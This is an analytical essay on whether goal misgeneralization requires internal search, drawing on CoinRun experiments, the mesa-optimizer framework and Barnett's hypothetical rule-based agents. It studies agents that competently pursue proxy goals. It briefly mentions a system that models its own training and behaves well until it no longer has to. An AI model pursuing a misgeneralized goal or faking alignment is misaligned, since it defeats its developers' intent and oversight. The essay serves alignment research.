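# Does goal misgeneralization need internal search? The evidence from model-free reinforcement learning agents

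## The claim and the terms it uses

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. In the training levels, a coin gave the only reward and always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right end of the level.

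The CoinRun agent was trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Its failure is an instance of goal misgeneralization, and AI safety researchers disagree about what internal processes such failures require. An influential account from 2019 traces misaligned goals (goals at odds with what the designers wanted) to systems that have learned to search, meaning that they compare options internally and pick whichever scores best on an objective of their own. The agent seems hard to reconcile with that account because nothing in its design makes it search or plan. But its design doesn't rule out planning either, and most of the disagreement arises because the design leaves this question open.

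### Capable, but after the wrong thing

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system stays capable in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which the reward was meant to produce (reach the coin), from the behavioural objective, which the agent appears to pursue (get to the right-hand end). A proxy is a feature or goal that matched the intended objective during training but stops matching it later.

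Many systems fail in new settings without misgeneralizing a goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show the difference with one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order by following a partner that knew the order. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of capability. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and repeatedly collected penalties, even though its inputs included its past reward. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random would have.

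Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly written reward. A flawed reward function lets a system score well by doing something its designers dislike, whereas a system whose goal has misgeneralized scores badly on the reward that trained it. In CoinRun, the reward correctly expressed "get the coin", giving 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. But the coin was always at the far right of the training levels, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" called for the same behaviour and earned the same reward. In Shah and colleagues' terms, the training experience was underspecified rather than incorrect.

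Langosco et al. and Shah et al. both define goal misgeneralization by behaviour, and Shah et al. state that their definition does not require an internal representation of a goal. Langosco et al. also list two preconditions: training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but diverges from it afterwards. Neither precondition concerns the algorithm the trained network runs. Internal search is therefore not part of the definition, but whether it contributes to goal misgeneralization remains an open question.

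### The 2019 account: goals that come with search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, policies, plans or the like for elements that score high on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". Behaviour alone does not qualify a system, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it reliably keeps water in the bottle. The cap runs no search, and the human who designed it did the optimizing.

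Hubinger, in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), called this a "very mechanistic" way to define optimization and named the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance as one alternative. Taking the intentional stance means treating a thing as having goals when that is a good way to predict its behavior. Shah and colleagues cite it as the inspiration for their own definition. The two literatures therefore use the word "goal" for different things, and some of the disagreement between them is about what the word means.

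Training is itself a search, since it looks through possible settings of a network's parameters for ones that earn more reward. Occasionally, on this account, what it finds is a network that performs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word they gloss as "below") and the objective it searches with its mesa-objective. They condense the relation between the two searches into a pair of formulas:

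$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \, \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, π for its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions), O_base for the reward used in training and O_mesa for the mesa-objective. The right-hand formula assumes that the network finds the best policy as measured by O_mesa. The left-hand formula describes the training process, and O_mesa does not appear in it. Training scores only the policy, so it does not rule out a mesa-objective that produces good behaviour on the training levels.

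In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" work equally well as goals during training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to either. Hubinger and colleagues expect agents to learn the proxy, "reach something red", fairly often, because a proxy can be simpler to describe and can take less computation at run time. Humans, for example, avoid pain directly rather than calculating how an injury would affect their chances of reproducing. When the setting changes, the mesa-optimizer still computes its actions from its mesa-objective, so it should keep pursuing that objective competently.

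Search would explain that last step, in which an agent competently reaches the wrong thing in a maze it has never seen. The ambiguity between doors and red things would affect any learner, whether or not it searches. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they are assuming search gives enough structure for coherent objectives, and that it remains "unclear both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient".

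Abram Demski raised the same issue in *Selection vs Control* (2019). He argued that the 2019 definition covers processes that try many options and keep the best, but excludes controllers, which act in the world only once and adjust as they go. Thermostats are controllers, and so are plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated environments with no apparent internal representation of a target. He thought a powerful controller of this kind might be severely misaligned without any internal search.

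### What "model-free" leaves open

In reinforcement learning, a model predicts what the environment will do next, given its present state and an action. Model-based agents have an explicit model, and many use it to search. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) describes how TD-MPC2, a leading method of this kind, picks an action. It generates a batch of candidate action sequences and runs each one through its learned model. It scores each sequence by adding the predicted rewards to an estimate of how good the final state is. The best sequences guide the next batch, and after several rounds the agent settles on a sequence, carries out only its first action, and starts again. This is planning at decision time, which means forming possible action sequences and evaluating their predicted consequences before acting.

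A model-free agent has no such machinery. The CoinRun agent belongs to a common model-free type, the actor-critic agent. The actor is the policy, which takes in an observation and returns a probability for each available action. The critic estimates how much reward lies ahead. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, give the basic training update for the actor as

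$$(g_t - v_\theta(h_t))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where h_t is what the agent has observed up to time t, a_t the action it took, g_t the reward it went on to collect (later rewards counting for less) and v_θ(h_t) the critic's estimate of that reward. If things went better than the critic estimated, the bracket is positive and the update makes the action more likely next time; if worse, less likely. The critic steadies the learning in this way, but the action itself comes from the actor. No step in the procedure has the agent imagine two futures and compare them.

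All of this describes how engineers built and trained the agent, but it leaves open what the finished network computes. The update above reinforces whatever internal computation led to reward, and in a game where looking ahead increases reward, that computation could be a form of looking ahead. Guez and colleagues imagined a network that has learned from examples to imitate a planning algorithm almost perfectly, and asked whether a definition of planning should exclude it because nobody gave it an explicit model. They sidestepped the question and tested for behavioural signs of planning, such as doing better with more time to compute.

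In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a model-free agent trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. The agent may make those predictions by any method, so it doesn't need an explicit model. They report that the Sokoban agent meets all three conditions, which is enough to show that a model-free agent can plan.

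The label "model-free" is imprecise even as a description of an agent's design. Chang and colleagues apply it to a method called MR.Q, although MR.Q's training includes predicting the next state and the reward. MR.Q uses those predictions only to shape its internal representations and chooses actions directly from its policy. Its learned model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's, yet it performed worse when Chang and colleagues added search. A network can therefore contain a usable model without searching with it, and the label does not reliably indicate whether it does either.

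Planning is slightly narrower than internal search, because it is search over sequences of actions. A network could in principle search over something else, such as single outputs, and a test for plans might miss it. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer also requires an objective function explicitly represented in the network, and the three conditions of Bush and colleagues can be met without locating one. Finding planning in an agent is therefore strong evidence that it is a mesa-optimizer, but may not be enough to prove it.

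### Three claims that run together

When people cite the CoinRun agent against the search-based framework, they may have any of three claims in mind:

- **Claim A:** goal misgeneralization can occur without internal search.
- **Claim B:** the well-known cases did occur without it.
- **Claim C:** the search-based framework is therefore unnecessary.

Claim A is about what is possible, and it appears in both of the 2022 papers. Shah and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization "can occur without explicit search as well", and Langosco and colleagues write that it can occur without mesa-optimization. A single example would establish the claim. The example can be hypothetical and need not be a trained network, as long as its workings make clear that it does not search and that its behaviour still fits the definition of goal misgeneralization. The claim depends on the narrow 2019 sense of "optimizer".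 Langosco and colleagues concede in a footnote that on a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization, goal misgeneralization and misaligned mesa-optimization may become the same thing, in which case A would be false by definition.

Claim B is about what particular networks computed, and A gives it very little support, because goal misgeneralization could be possible without internal search even if these networks did search. Langosco and colleagues did not make the stronger claim about their own agents, and write that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". The agents' behaviour alone can't settle the question either, since an agent that runs to the end of a level could be following a plan to get there or a habit of moving right.

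It is still reasonable to presume B. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expected that, for many models of their day, the training process would do most of the optimizing and produce a network of well-tuned heuristics. But this presumption doesn't establish B. That would require either explaining a network's computation in enough detail to show how it gets from image to action without comparing candidates, or looking for planning with a method that would have found it and finding none. A null result supports B only to the extent that the method can detect planning in an agent that does plan. Each agent also has to be examined separately, because one network may plan where another does not.

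If B were established for every famous case, the framework would be unnecessary for explaining those cases. Claim C is usually meant more broadly, and the broader claim does not follow. The framework mostly describes what may go wrong if training produces a system that searches, which Hubinger and colleagues expected mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. An agent that does not search does not meet that condition, so it cannot refute the framework's claims about systems that do. The framework also covers dangers that a habit of running right does not illustrate, such as a system that models its own training and behaves well until it no longer has to. Demski, though sympathetic to controllers, thought that explicitly planned betrayals of this sort were more likely to come from systems that plan.

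Support for C would have to come from a comparison, such as training searching and non-searching agents on the same ambiguous task and testing whether they learn the same wrong goals, keep them as persistently, and do as much damage pursuing them. If they did, search would add little to the explanation. A rival theory that predicted misaligned goals equally well in both kinds of system would also support C. Refuting B would not be enough to defend the framework. Even if the CoinRun agent had planned every jump, the placement of the coin in its training levels would still be a large part of why it planned a route to the wrong place.

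## Two imagined agents that pursue the wrong thing without searching

Matthew Barnett argued for claim A in two forum posts, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* in late 2019 and a follow-up on 12 January 2020. Both came before the 2022 paper in which Langosco and colleagues report what they call the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In each post, Barnett describes a hypothetical agent and stipulates how it works, so there is no doubt about what happens inside it. He argues that the agent could still competently pursue the wrong thing.

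### The nearest key

The agent in the 2019 post plays a game Barnett designed, set in a maze with keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by stepping on it. If it steps on a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening chests earns reward. In training, keys are scarce and chests are everywhere, so an agent that goes after keys will run into chests along the way, and "get keys" works about as well as "open chests". In a maze with many keys and few chests, the two goals lead to different behavior.

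Barnett imagines a small feedforward network that computes each action in one pass, keeps no memory between steps, and learns to move toward the closest key. In a reply to a commenter, he explained that the agent moves along the wall when there is no key on the board and otherwise heads for the key in sight. He points out that the network makes a selection only at its last layer, where it scores each possible move and picks the highest, though an observer might think that the agent ranks its options by how many keys they yield and picks the best.

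Taking the highest score can't count as search by itself. An image classifier also picks its highest-scoring label, and Hubinger and colleagues write that classifiers do not, in general, perform optimization. Finding the nearest key is a less clear case, because the network has to compare distances, and Barnett allows for "a very shallow search" once a key is within sight. A strict reader could call this a search over keys with closeness as the objective, and the 2019 definition sets no minimum size for a comparison to count as search.

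The nearest-key policy also doesn't quite maximize keys. Suppose the agent is in a corridor with five steps remaining. One key is two steps to its left, and three keys are three, four and five steps to its right. The nearest-key policy goes left, collects one key and runs out of steps before reaching another. An agent that compared whole routes would go right and collect three. The nearest-key agent does pursue keys, and would collect plenty in many mazes, but it acts like a maximizer only where going to the closest key also happens to collect the most keys.

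When a commenter asked for a realistic case of harmful failure without mesa-optimization, Barnett agreed that he hadn't adequately argued the point. He tried to give such a case in his January post.

### The red-seeking lander

Barnett took this example from Lunar Lander, a game in Gym, OpenAI's collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* describes the standard version, in which the agent has to land a small craft on a pad. The agent receives eight numbers: two for the craft's position, two for its velocity, one for its tilt, one for its speed of rotation, and two for whether each leg touches the ground. At each step the agent can fire the main engine or one of two side engines, or do nothing.

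In Barnett's version, the pad is red throughout training and the agent can see the colour. The agent is still rewarded for landing on the pad, which is the ground between the two flags. For the colour to matter, the pad must also move between training runs, a change Barnett doesn't mention. In the standard game it always sits at (0,0), so an agent could learn to fly to that point and ignore both the flags and the colour.

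The agent might then learn rules like these, which it applies over and over:

```
if red ground is to the left:    left thruster 45%, right thruster 50%
if red ground is to the right:   left thruster 50%, right thruster 45%
if red ground is directly below: both thrusters 35%
```

In a different environment, this lander starts above terrain where the real pad is blue and lies to the left, while a red crater lies to the right. On the first pass through the loop, the left thruster pushes harder because the red ground is to the right, and the craft leans and drifts right. The same rule fires on each pass until the crater is directly below. Then both thrusters drop to 35% and the craft sinks into the crater. The blue pad and its flags never affect the flight, because no rule refers to them. Barnett conceded that a safe landing in the wrong place is hardly a catastrophe, and suggested that readers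 who wanted a catastrophic example could imagine a vehicle driving into the crater instead.

Taken literally, the three rules would probably fly badly. They take no account of speed or tilt, so the craft would arrive over the crater still moving right and still turning. A crash would be a loss of capability rather than a misgeneralized goal, but the gap is easy to fill. The game's source code, *lunar_lander.py*, comes with a hand-written controller for demonstration landings. It computes a target tilt and a target height from the craft's horizontal position x and horizontal speed:

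$$\theta_{\text{target}} = 0.5\,x + v_x, \qquad y_{\text{target}} = 0.55\,|x|$$

It limits the target tilt to 0.4 radians either way, and then works out how far the craft is from both targets, with an allowance for how fast it is already turning (ω) and falling:

$$\Delta_\theta = 0.5\,(\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta) - \omega, \qquad \Delta_y = 0.5\,(y_{\text{target}} - y) - 0.5\,v_y$$

The main engine fires if the height correction Δ_y is larger than both 0.05 and the size of the tilt correction Δ_θ. Otherwise, a side engine corrects the tilt if it is off by enough, and no engine fires if it isn't. Once a leg touches the ground, the controller only slows the fall.

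In the standard game, x and y give the craft's position relative to the pad. If they instead give its position relative to the nearest red ground, the same controller steers toward red ground. Suppose the craft hangs upright and motionless with the crater to its right, at x = −0.6 and y = 1.0 in the game's units. The target tilt is −0.3, a lean to the right, and the target height is 0.33. The tilt correction is −0.15 and the height correction is about −0.34, so the main engine stays off and a side engine tips the craft to the right. Moments later, the craft might be at x = −0.3 and y = 0.4, leaning right by 0.1, moving right at 0.2 and falling at 0.4. The target tilt is now +0.05, a slight lean to the left that slows the drift. The tilt correction is 0.075 and the height correction is 0.083, so the main engine fires and slows the descent.

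The controller never predicts where an action would lead or compares alternatives. It calculates each action directly from the current numbers, which makes it a controller in the sense of *Selection vs Control*. It also works, at least in the standard game. Gym's test, in a copy of the file published by the software company Qodo, requires it to score more than 100 points from one fixed start, though Gymnasium counts a run as a solution only if it scores at least 200.

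Barnett noted that one could also describe the red-seeking lander as wanting the pad and being mistaken about where it is. He thought this worked as well as saying that it has the wrong goal, and that both descriptions model the lander from outside. The lander did locate the red ground correctly, which fits the wrong-goal description. Calling the failure a mistake also doesn't make it harmless, because more information about flags wouldn't change the behavior of an agent whose rules ignore them.

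### Reading an objective into the rules

Barnett called the general design a switch-case agent, after the programming statement that picks one of several branches. The agent classifies its situation and runs the sequence of actions for that case. To address the concern that only very simple agents could work this way, he imagined one with a huge number of subroutines, some of which could prove theorems or find the fastest route to Paris.

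Evan Hubinger replied that this larger agent was still an optimizer, just one with a switch statement to set its objective, and that it fitted the mesa-optimization framework neatly. Barnett asked how a switch statement sets an objective. He gave the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could say this person maximizes the chance of being a doctor in the heads case and a lawyer in the tails case, but this only repeats the instruction in a stranger form. In the same way, a calculator maximizes the probability of giving the outputs its source code produces. Barnett argued that if we can read an objective into a calculator, we learn nothing about how an agent works from being able to read one into it.

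Hubinger and colleagues had made nearly the same point in 2019. They wrote that arguably any system, even a brick, has a behavioural objective, and that for a system that doesn't optimize, this objective may be no more than "1 if it takes the actions it in fact takes, and 0 otherwise". Their definition of an optimizer depends on internal structure, and by that definition the red lander is not one. Its three rules amount to a table with three rows, and they noted that a tabular model, which learns a separate output for every input, "will never be a mesa-optimizer".

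Assuming that the lander's goal is to reach red ground helps us predict what it will do in new conditions. If we move the crater, start the craft somewhere else or hit it with a gust of wind, it should still end up on red ground, at least with the better controller. Assigning the calculator an objective doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from its source code. This difference answers the objection that, if Barnett's argument lets us read objectives into anything, the lander's goal may be as empty as the calculator's, leaving nothing to misgeneralize. *The ground of optimization* uses the same difference to define an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a small set of target ones, "despite perturbations". The lander and its terrain fit that definition without any internal search.

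Hubinger accepted that environments like the three-rule lander's, or his own maze, can yield simple examples that at least look like capability generalizing without the objective. He defended the framework only for larger agents. Barnett worried that a tool built to find "the objective" inside a network would fail on a larger agent that is really a nest of if-statements. Hubinger thought a fixed set of cases would be easy enough to understand, and that most of the difficulty would lie in understanding the optimization. He was more concerned about an agent whose objective keeps changing in response to its own optimization, as he thought human objectives do.

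### Subroutines that search

Another commenter objected that computing the fastest route to Paris surely involves search, and that if the agent's subroutines search over actions, the agent isn't an example of doing without search. Barnett answered that the misalignment is in the outer rules that call the subroutine, not in the search. The commenter, who had thought Barnett meant agents with no internal search at all, then withdrew the objection.

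Barnett's answer fits some agents better than others. Imagine a delivery robot that should go to the building with the customer's name on it, but has learned the rule "if a red building is in view, get a route to it from the route-finder". The route-finder works as its designers intended, finding short routes to whatever address it is given. The error lies in the rule that supplies the address, which supports Barnett. However, once it has the address, the route-finder compares candidate routes by how quickly they reach the red building. This is a search guided by a misaligned objective represented inside the system, so Hubinger's description fits as well. Whether the address counts as part of the rules or part of the objective is largely a matter of definition.

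The agent in the commenter's example follows one fixed rule when it is in pain and another when it sees an attractive mate. In every other situation, it searches for the action expected to produce the most grandchildren. Although it is structured as a switch-case agent, nearly everything clever it does comes from the search, so it would be unreasonable to call it a non-searching agent. The version with searching subroutines therefore can't support claim A, which has to rest on agents like the lander. At most, this version supports the weaker claim that a system that searches can go wrong somewhere other than in the search.

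### Whether dangerous skill needs search

Hubinger's other reply was that an agent still needs optimization to get capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he said he was quite uncertain about this. The 2019 paper contains an argument for something close to it. Suppose a task comes in N variants, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can apply a total of P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of policies still in the running. It can spend f(x) of those bits on building a search procedure that contributes x bits to every variant at run time, and it spreads the rest over the N variants. Each variant then gets

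$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest.

For illustration, suppose P is 1,000 bits and a search procedure uses 400 of them and contributes 20 bits to each variant. With 10 variants, search lowers the bits each one gets from 100 to 80, but with 1,000 variants it raises them from 1 to 20.6. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it explains why the lander is a poor guide to more demanding tasks. One set of rules serves every starting position of the lander, so N is effectively 1 and training would not favor search.

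Barnett saw no fundamental barrier to a switch-case agent becoming highly competent, since its subroutines could be arbitrarily complex and some of them could search. He concedes much of Hubinger's point by allowing subroutines that search, because the agent's competence would then come partly from search. Complex subroutines could also make an agent competent without search, at least in principle. The commenter who raised the route to Paris agreed that a large enough look-up table would work, but doubted that it could compete with agents that search, and asked why humans had evolved to search over actions if bundles of heuristics would have served as well.

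A modest amount of search may also be enough to make an agent dangerous. In the discussion of the 2019 post, a commenter imagined a prisoner who lives like any other inmate for 23 hours a day and works on escaping for one. A prison architect should treat him much like a prisoner who thinks only about escaping. On this view, an agent could consist mostly of rules, as Barnett expected, and its most dangerous behaviour could still come from the part that searches.

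None of this counts against claim A, which doesn't require any particular level of danger. The lander is enough to establish the claim because, with the controller from the game's source code, it flies competently but lands in the wrong place, and we can inspect every step of its computation.

### From imagined rules to trained networks

Barnett supplies the lander's rules himself, so we can inspect them, but for the same reason the example can't support claim B. He says only that an agent "may" pick up on redness. A network trained on red pads could learn similar rules, or it could learn to predict a few seconds of flight under different engine settings and choose the setting that brings it closest to red ground. The second kind of network would resemble the maze agent in the 2019 paper, with craters in place of doors, and would land in the same crater as the rule-based lander.

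Thought experiments can make one of these possibilities more plausible than the other. Landing takes only a few lines of arithmetic, which is some reason to expect training to find a rule like that before a planner. This reason weakens as tasks get harder, and it doesn't show what any particular network learned. The nearest-key policy doesn't show that either, because it was Barnett's guess about what a small feedforward network would do in a game he hadn't yet trained one to play.

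## CoinRun: the agent that runs to the end of the level

Unlike the lander's rules, the CoinRun agent's rules came from training, and researchers have to infer them from the agent's behaviour and activations (the numbers its layers compute as it runs). CoinRun is still a standard illustration of goal misgeneralization, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses it to introduce the idea.

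### The training and the test

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left of a level and faces hazards such as buzzsaws and pits on its way. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. In these levels, they put the coin next to the wall at the far right, and touching the coin ended the attempt.

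That many levels makes it hard to succeed by memorizing routes. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Understanding RL Vision* by training their own CoinRun agents. Agents trained on 100 levels completed 62 to 64% of unseen levels, and agents trained on 100,000 completed more than 99%. But the levels vary only in layout, and the coin is always at the end.

Langosco and colleagues used a feedforward network that receives a single image and passes it through convolutional layers shared by the actor and the critic. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

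In the test levels, the coin lay in a random place that the agent could reach. Agents consistently learned to run past it when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. Their conference slides show this alongside a loss of capability in the same game, which they caused by changing the contrast of the image.

### How much the coin matters

An agent that always runs to the end will bump into some coins on the way, so the number of coins it collects doesn't show whether it is trying to get them. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Even when the coin had always been at the end in training, their agent collected coins slightly more often than this baseline, so seeing the coin apparently had some effect on what the agent did.

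Shah and colleagues found almost no such effect when they repeated the experiment. Their agent earned nearly the same average reward over 1,000 attempts whether or not the coin was visible. They trained it with a different algorithm, V-MPO, and gave it a memory that carries information from one step to the next. The failure therefore doesn't depend on PPO or on the agent lacking memory.

In another comparison, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested their standard agent against a baseline that switched randomly between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, and the baseline got it in 55.50%. With that many levels, chance would shift the agent's score by only a few tenths of a percentage point, so the difference of 3.63 points probably isn't noise. However, the agent and the baseline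 differ in skill as well as in how they respond to coins. The agent avoids monsters and lava, so it may pass more coins before it dies, which Armstrong and colleagues consider a plausible explanation. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it while the coin was in view behind the agent.

The invisible coin gives a better-controlled comparison because the agent stays the same and only the coin's visibility changes. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one Langosco and colleagues reported and that the baselines differ, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

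Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Random placement in just 2% of levels, about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. A reader commenting on an earlier account of the experiment, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), estimated from its chart that 2% had cut the failures to a third. He also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins rose. He guessed that these agents had learned that running right wasn't enough, but weren't yet competent at anything more complicated.

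Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions instead. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level, so it can't have learned a list of places where coins appear.

These results are good evidence that the placement of the coin in training caused the failure. They are much weaker evidence about whether the agent searches, because that placement would have made the goal ambiguous for a planner as well as for an agent that only reacts to what it sees.

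Armstrong and colleagues also tried to correct the agent without giving it any reward in the test levels. Their method, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, compared images from the new levels with images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. After a person chose the coin reward, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on its own estimate of that reward. It got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A version that needed no human choice and aimed for the average of both candidates got it in 65.42%.

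The extra training was a two-thousandth of the original 200 million steps. Shah and colleagues provisionally count a system as capable of a task if it can quickly be tuned to do it, and by that definition the standard agent already had much of the skill it needed to go after coins. However, outsiders can't examine the algorithm behind the result.

### What the critic values

The agent might have learned to move right, or it might have learned to head for the tall wall that ended every training level. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic and the actor separately and found a different answer for each.

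The critic assigned much higher values to images from the end of a CoinRun level than to images from elsewhere in the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The comparison used 950 images from different stages, some with a visible coin and some without. In training, reaching the end had predicted the reward as reliably as the coin did.

This seems to conflict with Hilton and colleagues' earlier finding that coins raised their critic's estimate in ordinary levels. In one case, the network detected a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as a coin, and the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. But when jbkjr and Langosco tested the same published network in levels where the coin had been moved, it ran past the coin, as their own agent did, and the coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate.

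An earlier example from Hilton and colleagues helps explain how both findings could hold. Suppose the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall, or it could add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. In training the coin and the wall appear together, so both versions give the same total and earn the same score. In a level where the coin appears alone, the first version adds 1 point and the second adds 3. How a network divides credit between two things that always occur together is therefore a poor guide to what it will do when one appears without the other.

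jbkjr and Langosco had less success tracing what had changed inside the network. In ordinary levels, one feature (a pattern of activation that responds to a particular kind of thing) responded to coins. When they repeated the analysis with moved coins, several features responded to coins, but also to buzzsaws or coloured ground, and they called the results "somewhat inconclusive". Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to *Understanding RL Vision*, replied that the published network had been trained on an older version of CoinRun, so the test images were more unfamiliar to it than jbkjr and Langosco may have realized. He added that they had used the altered levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure the effect of those features, so they might have missed a coin feature that still mattered a little.

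### The permeable wall

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent had learned to move right or to move to the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and moved right through it every time. The critic's value estimates did not match this behaviour. In a typical run, they peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training.

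If the actor planned its way to whatever state the critic valued most, it should have stopped at the wall or turned back after passing through. It did neither in any of the 114 cases, which is good evidence against this kind of search. The agent's design doesn't provide for it either, because the agent doesn't use the value estimate directly to choose its actions, as jbkjr and Langosco point out. Training could still have produced something similar in the layers that the actor and critic share, so the test is stronger evidence than the design.

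The evidence has a gap, though, because walls were always solid in training. A planner might predict that running into a wall would leave it standing in front of the wall, where the critic's estimate is highest. It would then run through the permeable wall by mistake. It is harder to explain why it would keep going right, away from the wall, although everything it saw there would have been unfamiliar. So the test is strongest against a planner that could have predicted what the altered wall would do.

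The test is not evidence against an actor that plans towards its own objective. A network could compare a few possible jumps at each step, predict which will get it furthest to the right alive, and take that one. This network would also pass through the wall all 114 times. It would be a mesa-optimizer under the 2019 definition if it represented "further right" explicitly, and that definition does not require its objective to match the critic's output.

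The mismatch also makes the critic an unreliable guide to the objective an agent pursues. The critic is the only part of the design that assigns values to states, but its estimates would have indicated the wrong objective for the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues add that an agent could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value of every state.

They attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases, meaning that the actor and the critic tend to settle on different solutions when the training data allow several. The way training levels ended probably contributed, because touching the coin finished the attempt and the actor never had to decide what to do at the wall afterwards. Until the agent touched the coin, "keep going right" and "go to the wall" required the same actions. The critic has to tell states apart by how close they are to a reward, whereas the actor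 only needs to produce the right action in each.

### A goal or a reflex

In the 2021 account, "move right" is an action-space proxy, meaning it can be stated in terms of the agent's actions without mentioning anything in the image. An agent could follow it by pressing right unless a hazard is close, and jumping when one is. This agent would have no representation of the end of the level. It would still meet the behavioural definitions of goal misgeneralization, because it skilfully reaches the end of many different levels, though in ordinary speech "reflex" describes what the agent has learned at least as well as "goal" does.

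The strongest reason to suspect something more is that the agent jumps over things. Jumping well seems to require a prediction of where the jump will end. But in a game with fixed physics, a rule can do the same work. Suppose that the agent runs at speed v, stays in the air for a time T, and is a distance d from the edge of a pit of width w. If the ground is level, a jump will clear the pit when

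$$vT \geq d + w, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad d \leq vT - w$$

If the agent covers half a tile per step and stays in the air for 12 steps, it travels 6 tiles in a jump, so it should jump over a 4-tile pit once the edge is within 2 tiles. A planner could work this out by simulating the jump, but a network could also store the 2-tile threshold and compare it with the distance in the image. Training would have made jumps that ended in a pit less likely and successful jumps more likely, so the network could learn roughly the right threshold without predicting where a jump will land. The agent can also correct small errors in mid-air, because left and right still have some effect there.

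The version of CoinRun that Hilton and colleagues used shows the agent's horizontal and vertical speed as two grey squares in the corner of the image, but Hilton noted that the Procgen version lacks them. An agent that sees only one frame of the Procgen version would have to infer its speed from its pose and surroundings, which would make it difficult to simulate a jump accurately. If the agent nearly always runs right at full speed, however, a rule that uses only distance would usually work. This fits the reflex explanation slightly better, though a planner could also assume that it is running at full speed.

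Avoiding moving enemies also seems to require predicting where they will be. Hilton and colleagues found one feature that responded to enemies moving left and another to things moving right. They edited the network's weights so that later layers could no longer use a chosen feature, and ran each edited network on 10,000 levels. Without the feature for left-moving enemies, the share of levels lost to those enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69%, while losses to buzzsaws hardly changed. Without the buzzsaw feature, losses to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%.

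These edits are strong evidence that the network detects particular hazards and that its behaviour depends on detecting them. But both a reflex and a plan would need this information. Without the feature, the agent would collide with the enemy whether it follows a rule for jumping early when an enemy approaches or predicts the enemy's path, because it has to detect the enemy to do either.

The network's rare mistakes are similarly ambiguous. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent drifted too far right and hit it. In another, the platform where the agent would have landed dropped below the visible area, and the agent fell short. Hilton and colleagues attribute such failures to the network's lack of memory, which would affect a planner that started afresh at every step just as badly. A third mistake looks more like a misfiring reflex. The agent pressed down while standing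 on a box, apparently to delay a jump, and stepped off onto an enemy. Looking even one step ahead might have prevented this. But the agent picks its actions at random from the probabilities it computes, and unlucky picks often contributed to its failures.

Levels that require a long detour to the left would be a better test. An agent that acts on reflexes should get stuck in them unless similar detours in training had taught it a rule for turning back, while an agent that plans a route to the right-hand end might find its way round. Armstrong and colleagues describe a level in which their standard agent stayed on the left, away from some monsters. A learned rule for avoiding hazards could have overridden its habit of moving right, but a planner that found no safe route would also have stayed there.

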